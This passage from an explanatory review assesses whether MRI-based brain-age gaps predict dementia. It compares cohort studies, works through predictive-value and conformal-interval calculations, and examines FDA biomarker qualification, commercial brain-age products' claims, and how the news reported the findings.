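| Group | Already in the model | HR per year of gap | C-index without gap | C-index with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective decline | Age, sex, MMSE | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
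| Subjective decline | The same plus visual ratings | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Subjective decline | The same plus amyloid status | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| MCI | Age, sex, MMSE | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| MCI | The same plus visual ratings | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| MCI | The same plus amyloid status | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In people with subjective decline, the gap still predicted dementia as other predictors were added, and its hazard ratio hardly changed. Including the gap raised the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, by 0.05 over age, sex and the MMSE, by 0.02 once the visual ratings were included, and not at all once amyloid status was. Each C-index in this group has a standard deviation of 0.04, so even the first improvement is uncertain. De Vries and colleagues see a role for the gap when amyloid results are unavailable, as is common in subjective decline because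 guidelines generally do not recommend amyloid testing.

In MCI, the brain-age gap did not improve the ranking by risk of decline, whereas amyloid status raised the C-index from 0.63 to 0.69 in the same patients.

The team repeated the analysis with cNeuro, a commercial package whose maker, Combinostics, employs one of the researchers. Its hazard ratios were higher (1.17 in subjective decline and 1.04 in MCI after adjustment for visual ratings), and the MCI result was significant. The gap's failure in MCI may therefore be partly due to brainageR.

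De Vries and colleagues also looked for a cut-off in the brain-age gap that could be used to reassure people with subjective decline, and −2.6 years worked best in their data. Of the people below it, 99 per cent were free of dementia after two years and 91 per cent after ten. Between 5 and 31 per cent of those above it developed dementia, depending on the length of follow-up.

The two-year figure is less impressive than it looks. If the 5 per cent refers to the two-year mark, as seems likely, then between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole group had dementia by then, because the overall share must lie between the shares below and above the cut-off. A doctor who told every patient they would not develop dementia within two years, without looking at the brain-age gap, would have been right at least 95 per cent of the time. The ten-year difference, 9 per cent against 31, is more useful, but few patients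 had been followed for that long. The team also chose the cut-off using the same patients it then described, and it warns that one cut-off may not suit every scanner.

Patients with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) were at high risk of dementia even when their brain-age gap was low. An estimated 72 per cent of those below the best cut-off (+1.94 years) developed dementia within ten years, compared with 91 per cent of those above it.

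A November 2026 study by Odelia Elkana and Iman Beheshti in the *Journal of Alzheimer's Disease* is more favourable to the gap in MCI. It covered 623 people, about half of them with MCI. Among those with MCI, a larger gap went with a higher risk of progression to Alzheimer's disease, even after the researchers adjusted for amyloid and tau, according to גואטה (2026), in *בן כמה המוח שלכם?* ("How old is your brain?"), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. De Vries and colleagues also found a link that survived adjustment in subjective decline, but it did not improve the ranking.

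*Enhancing brain age estimation with structural MRI and synthesized cerebral blood volume* (Jomsky, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Columbia University model that uses one network to estimate a map of blood volume from an ordinary T1-weighted scan and another to predict age from the map. In ADNI, the resulting gap differed between people with stable MCI and people whose MCI progressed (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸). That p-value does not show how well the gap would rank individual patients or whether it adds predictive information beyond their age and memory scores.

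### Why the studies disagree

Dörfel and colleagues found that the gap was of little use in healthy people and more useful in those with MCI, whereas De Vries and colleagues found it most useful in people with normal test results. The two groups with normal results differed, however. ADNI's healthy participants were research volunteers with an average age of 72. The Amsterdam patients had an average age of 61 and had gone to a specialist clinic because they were worried. More than a quarter of those with a known amyloid status were amyloid-positive.

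Age probably matters, because disease raises the gap more clearly in younger people. In the Korean study, the AUROC for telling patients with dementia from the rest was 0.87 in people under 70 and 0.76 in the whole sample. The outcomes also differed, since Dörfel and colleagues counted a change from normal cognition to MCI, a smaller and less certain step than the dementia that De Vries and colleagues used as their outcome.

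Most patients with MCI already have some atrophy, and its cause may predict how fast they will decline better than its amount does. Among the Amsterdam patients with MCI and a known amyloid status, 84 per cent of those who progressed were amyloid-positive, compared with 53 per cent of those who did not. The two groups' visual atrophy ratings did not differ significantly.

The choice of comparison also affects how good the gap looks. Karim and colleagues compared it with ratings and a 30-point test, and the gap did better. When Biondo and colleagues adjusted for brain volume, the gap still had a small effect. De Vries and colleagues cite a study of people living in the community in which each additional year of gap was associated with a 9 per cent higher risk of dementia, even after adjustment for total and regional brain volumes. The ADNI result contradicts these findings less than it seems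 to. Dörfel and colleagues compared the gap with grey matter volume but did not report whether the two together predicted better than either alone.

Hippocampal volume is a stronger simple comparison than total grey matter volume, since it was more sensitive to tau than the brain-age gap was in *Reconsidering Brain Age*. A gap that only matches total grey matter volume might do worse than a measurement chosen for the disease in question.

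## What a gap can tell one patient

Group studies show how large a gap patients tend to have, but a doctor with one scan needs to know how likely it is that a person with a given gap has the disease. That likelihood depends on both the gap and how common the disease is among the people scanned.

Suppose healthy people have an average gap of 0 years and patients an average of +5, with a standard deviation of 5 years in both groups. The effect size (d) is then 1, about what Liang and colleagues found in Alzheimer's dementia. A clinic scans 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and flags everyone with a gap above +5. It flags 50 of the 100 patients and 143 (16 per cent) of the 900 people without the disease.

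chance of illness if flagged = 50 / (50 + 143) = 26%

The flag raises the chance of illness from 10 to 26 per cent. Not being flagged lowers it only to 6 per cent, because 50 of the 807 unflagged people are also ill. The same cut-off gives very different probabilities in other settings.

| Share of those scanned who are ill | Ill among people flagged | Ill among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.6% |
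| 10% | 26% | 6% |
| 50% | 76% | 37% |

For a disease with a d of 0.45, the figure for MCI, the 26 per cent falls to 17.

A patient's report would normally give the gap itself, and that allows a finer calculation. The odds of illness are the odds before the scan multiplied by the height of the patients' curve at that gap divided by the height of the healthy curve. With the numbers above this works out as

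odds after the scan = odds before the scan × e^(0.2 × gap − 0.5)

When 10 per cent of those scanned are ill, a gap of +2.5 years leaves a person's chance of illness at 10 per cent. The chance is 15 per cent at +5 years and 33 per cent at +10. It exceeds 50 per cent only when the gap is above about +13.5 years, and fewer than one patient in 20 has a gap that large.

All this assumes that healthy people average zero on the clinic's own scanner. If a clinic switched to a faster sequence like the one Navarro-González and colleagues tested but kept its cut-off, a 3-year drop in gaps would reduce the number of patients it detected from 50 in 100 to 27.

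### A range around one prediction

A predicted age of 68 is less exact than it looks, so several groups have tried to give a range with it. *An Uncertainty-Aware, Shareable and Transparent Neural Network Architecture for Brain-Age Modeling*, which introduced the MCCQRNN network, distinguishes two sources of error. One is noise in the data, since healthy people of the same age have different brains and scans are imperfect. The other is the limits of the model's training data, which cause the most error for the kinds of people who were rare in it.

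The network captures the noise by estimating many quantiles of age instead of a single age. Of 100 healthy people with such a scan, 95 should be younger than the 95 per cent quantile. The network learns this quantile through training that penalises a prediction one year too low 19 times as much as a prediction one year too high. It captures the ignorance by repeating each prediction many times with dropout left on. The predictions vary more where the training data gave less guidance.

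The team then divided each person's gap by the standard deviation of that person's predictions. In the German training cohort, this removed a link between the gap and body mass index (p = 0.008 before, 0.70 after). In a comparison of 1,541 people with depression and 1,612 from the general population, the adjusted gap showed a difference that the ordinary gap had missed (p = 0.20 before, 0.018 after). But it accounted for only about 0.2 per cent of the variation between people in that comparison, which is too little to help assess an individual. The adjustment also did not remove age bias. In one outside sample, the correlation between gap and age went from −0.70 to −0.75.

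Quantiles from a network can be wrong, and a later method corrects them. Ernsting, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *From Group-Differences to Single-Subject Probability*, used conformal prediction, which checks a finished model against people it has never seen. They kept 1,000 healthy volunteers out of the training and had the network give each one an interval, for example from the 5 to the 95 per cent quantile. Each volunteer's score is the number of years by which their real age falls outside the interval, and it is negative if the age falls inside:

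score = the larger of (lower limit − age) and (age − upper limit)

For a 90 per cent interval, the method takes the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores and widens every future interval by that many years at each end. If that score is 1.5, an interval of 61 to 71 becomes 59.5 to 72.5. However inaccurate the network is, the widened intervals will contain a new person's real age 90 to 90.1 per cent of the time, if that person comes from the same population as the 1,000.

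The guarantee concerns real age, which the clinic already knows. If a healthy-looking 55-year-old has an interval of 59.5 to 72.5, the interval shows only that the scan is unusual for someone of 55. Ernsting and colleagues convert this into a score from −50 to +50 and call it the probability of accelerated brain ageing, but it is closer to a percentile. If the intervals are accurate, about one healthy person in 20 will score above +45. In the clinic with 1,000 people, 5 per cent of healthy people would have a gap above +8.2 years, and 37 per cent of all the people above that cut-off would be ill.

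The guarantee holds only on average across participants, although the paper describes it as holding for each one. In a sample with three 50-year-olds for every 70-year-old, the intervals could contain the real age of 95 per cent of the 50-year-olds and 75 per cent of the 70-year-olds and still average 90 per cent. The guarantee also no longer applies when the population changes. All the calibration volunteers were Germans aged 20 to 72, scanned on identical Siemens machines, while many people in ADNI are over 72 and were scanned on other equipment.

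An interval also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model. Dörfel and colleagues found that different packages could give the same healthy person very different gaps, and an interval from a single package would not show this. An interval doesn't identify the cause of a large gap either.

Ernsting and colleagues conclude from group comparisons that their method makes brain age usable in the clinic for the first time. Healthy people in ADNI had lower scores than people with MCI or dementia (p < 0.001 for both), but the difference between MCI and dementia was barely significant (p = 0.047). They do not report how many individuals the score would classify correctly.

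### What a regulator would ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can qualify a biomarker, which means accepting it for a stated purpose in drug development. The FDA's draft guidance *Biomarker Qualification* (2018) calls that purpose the context of use, which consists of a biomarker category and a specific proposed use. Each application should have only one context of use.

A context of use must be more specific than "brain health". A gap that helps to decide whether someone has Alzheimer's disease is a diagnostic biomarker, one that forecasts decline is prognostic, and one that tracks a known disease is a monitoring biomarker. Evidence for one use does not carry over to the others. The FDA's guidance gives the example of a prognostic biomarker for choosing participants for Alzheimer's trials. If the biomarker failed to pick out the people who decline fast, the trial would be too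 small, so the FDA suggests recalculating the sample size partway through.

The FDA asks for two kinds of evidence in its outline for applications. Analytical validation establishes that the measurement is accurate and repeatable. Bos and colleagues found that brain age is much less repeatable across scanners than on one scanner, which would be a serious obstacle to analytical validation. Clinical validation establishes that the number relates to the outcome named in the context of use. The work by De Vries and colleagues on reassuring people with subjective decline comes closest to clinical validation because it has a defined group of patients, an outcome and a cut-off, but nobody has yet tested that cut-off in other patients.

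Two other requests in the guidance are hard to meet with brain age. If a biomarker combines several measurements with different weights, the application should give a biological reason for the weights, which is hard to do for a network with millions of them. Applicants must also explain what the biomarker adds to existing tools. Dörfel and colleagues compared six brain-age packages with grey matter volume and concluded that brain age has limited clinical utility as a biomarker of ageing.

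According to the *Preliminary Policy Roadmap Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) from Duke-Margolis, a health policy institute at Duke University, qualification remains an important route for a biomarker that many drug programmes will share, but a company can also present biomarker evidence in its application for a single drug. Gaser and colleagues judged in 2024 that brain age was not mature enough for hospitals. They point out that most models were trained on high-resolution research scans, whereas routine hospital scans are often low-resolution stacks of slices.

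### Products on sale

Software sold to hospitals goes through a separate process for medical devices. The usual American route, 510(k) clearance, requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

One cleared product is called Brain Age. Its maker, the radiology company DeepHealth, announced in May 2026 that the product had also received the CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, and that the American imaging chain RadNet was already using it (DeepHealth, 2026). However, DeepHealth's *Neuro Solutions* describes a tool that measures the volumes of brain structures and ranks them as percentiles for a person's age and sex, and it does not mention a predicted age.

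The announcement also reports that Brain Age has 92 per cent sensitivity for hippocampal atrophy specific to Alzheimer's disease, based on preliminary data from 226 older patients in Rome. Sensitivity means little without specificity, the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears, and the announcement doesn't report it. In the clinic with 1,000 people, a cut-off of −2 years would flag 92 per cent of the patients but also 66 per cent of everyone else.

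Other cleared software also reports volumes. The FDA clearance for Neurophet AQUA covers measuring brain structures and comparing them with reference percentiles. QP-Brain has a similar purpose. Under its indications for use, which Innolitics reproduces, clinicians should not base decisions about a patient on its results alone. BrainSee has a much more specific purpose. According to Alzforum's *FDA Approves BrainSee, AI Software That Purportedly Predicts AD*, it combines an MRI scan with cognitive test scores to estimate the chance that a person with MCI will develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years. This is effectively a context of use, though it isn't called one, and a patient can understand the resulting risk more directly than an age.

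Companies that sell a predicted age usually market it as a wellness product. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out a lenient policy for low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software*, these products must avoid claims about disease, diagnosis or clinical management.

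Kernel, for example, sells a brain age based on a headset that measures the brain with light. A sample report from October 2025 (Kernel, 2025) gives a brain age of 36.9, which is 7.9 years above the customer's real age of 29. But the average brain age in the customer's peer group is 38.3, which is 1.4 years higher than the customer's, and the report also describes the score as younger than that of 59 per cent of people the same age. The two messages conflict because the model overestimates the ages of people around 29 by about 9 years. This is ordinary age bias, and the report gives the 7.9-year gap without correcting for it.

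Kernel recommends repeated measurements to see whether diet, exercise or training is working, and its Kernel BrainAge page invites customers to compete with friends and family. It reports a test–retest reliability of 1.9 years but doesn't define the term. If that is the average difference between two sessions, the minimal detectable change is about 4.7 years. If it is the standard error of measurement, the minimal detectable change is about 5.3 years. Few lifestyle changes are likely to have an effect that large.

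Sens.ai advertises its EEG measure, BrainYears, under the heading *MRI-Level Brain Age. From a Wearable*. The page cites research on nearly 45,000 people in which a fast-ageing brain raised the risk of death by 182 per cent. That research estimated each organ's age from blood proteins, so its results do not transfer to an EEG headset. In *Who is BrainYears™ for?*, the company calls the product a wellness tool and not a diagnostic device, but also promises clinicians it can inform care plans, which comes close to a claim about clinical management.

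The founder of another company, NeuroAge, says in Longevity.Technology's *New brain aging test aims to predict dementia risk* that people whose brains are five years younger are six times less likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, and she recommends testing from about age 25. A sixfold difference over five years requires a hazard ratio of about 1.43 per year of gap. The highest figure in the Amsterdam study, among people already worried enough to visit a memory clinic, was 1.17, which gives a factor of 2.2 over five years.

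How customers react to such numbers is harder to judge from these companies' material. Liveforever.club's *Phil Newman reviews BrainKey's brain scan analysis service* (2022) describes one man's reaction to an MRI-based report he bought. It put his brain age at 52 when he was 55, and he felt that some detail was lacking. A gap of −3 years is well within the error of any current model, so it gave him little reason to feel relieved or change his habits. A single customer of a longevity service is also a poor guide to how an anxious patient would react to a gap of +8 years.

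### Trials of anti-amyloid drugs

Gaser and colleagues hope that clinical trials will use the gap to test whether a treatment slows brain ageing. Anti-amyloid antibodies, which clear plaques from the brain, are the obvious candidates for such a test, but no trial of them appears to have used the gap as a main outcome. The phase 3 trials of two of these antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, relied mainly on scales of memory and daily function, and also measured brain volume.

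Patients on the amyloid-clearing drugs lost more brain volume than patients on placebo, the opposite of what researchers had expected, though the same thing had happened years earlier in the first trial of immunisation against amyloid. The reason is still unclear. Removing plaques and the swelling around them might shrink the tissue without killing nerve cells, or the drugs might speed up the loss of nerve cells. A structural brain-age model would probably give a higher age in both cases, because it learned to associate shrinkage with age. A drug that helped patients could therefore increase their brain-age gaps.

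The gap would be a weak trial outcome even without this problem. At the rate Scheffel and Sihag found in MCI, the extra growth of the gap in amyloid-positive people would total only 0.56 years over an 18-month trial. A drug that removed 30 per cent of this extra growth would make a difference of 0.17 years. With a model as repeatable as MCCQRNN, measurement error alone would mean that a trial needed about 2,000 people in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

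Simpler features of a scan may be more useful than a brain-age gap to patients considering treatment. *Baseline MRI markers and clinical outcomes during anti-amyloid β therapy* followed 161 patients who received lecanemab or donanemab at a Japanese dementia centre. Severe atrophy of the medial temporal lobes predicted greater worsening after a year on lecanemab. Patients with at least one microbleed, a tiny deposit of old blood, had a 14-fold higher risk of further bleeding as a side effect.

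### "Accelerated ageing" in the news

University and news reports in 2026 often described a large gap as fast ageing. *AI-enabled measures of brain age offer insights on dementia, more* (Medzerian, 2026) reports on a University of Southern California model that estimates an age for every point in the brain. The article describes "accelerated aging" in regions that Alzheimer's disease affects early, and quotes the study's leader, Andrei Irimia, on finding where the brain "is aging faster than expected". The reported results compare groups of people, so they show that the hippocampus looks old in patients but not how fast it is ageing.

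The article also reports that the frontal and temporal lobes looked older than the parietal and occipital lobes in healthy adults. Faster ageing could explain this, but so could age bias, which would be stronger in regions that contain less information about age and would make them look too young in older people. The article does include Irimia's warning that the method is still a research tool. A summary for clinicians the next day, epocrates' *AI-based brain age maps dementia stages* (2026), was more cautious, noting that the clearest signal came from patients who already had a diagnosis, not from the earlier stages where a marker would change their care.

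Scripps News used the headline *Brain scans reveal which disorders may accelerate brain aging*, and Broderick (2026) summarised the finding as "distinct patterns of accelerated brain aging" across neurological and psychiatric conditions. This description fits the PLOS Medicine study by Liang and colleagues, although the page's summary does not name it. If that is the study, the headline goes beyond the evidence, because a case-control comparison cannot show that a disorder caused the difference between groups or that anyone's brain was ageing faster.

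In a caption on another University of Southern California page, Bathurst (2026) describes a system called NeuroChron that turns MRI scans into "predictive biomarkers". This is an overstatement, because the FDA uses that term for biomarkers that identify people who are likely to respond to a particular treatment, which a brain age does not do. The FDA's term for a biomarker that forecasts decline is "prognostic".

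HospiMedica summarized the Amsterdam study by De Vries and colleagues under the headline *AI-Derived Brain Age from MRI Predicts Future Dementia Risk* (2026). This is true of the patients as a group, but the headline omits that the gap did not improve the ranking of patients with MCI. According to 2 Minute Medicine, which condenses journal articles for doctors, the gap is likely to be useful for identifying low-risk patients and reassuring the "worried well", but not in MCI, where visual ratings already supply most of the useful information.
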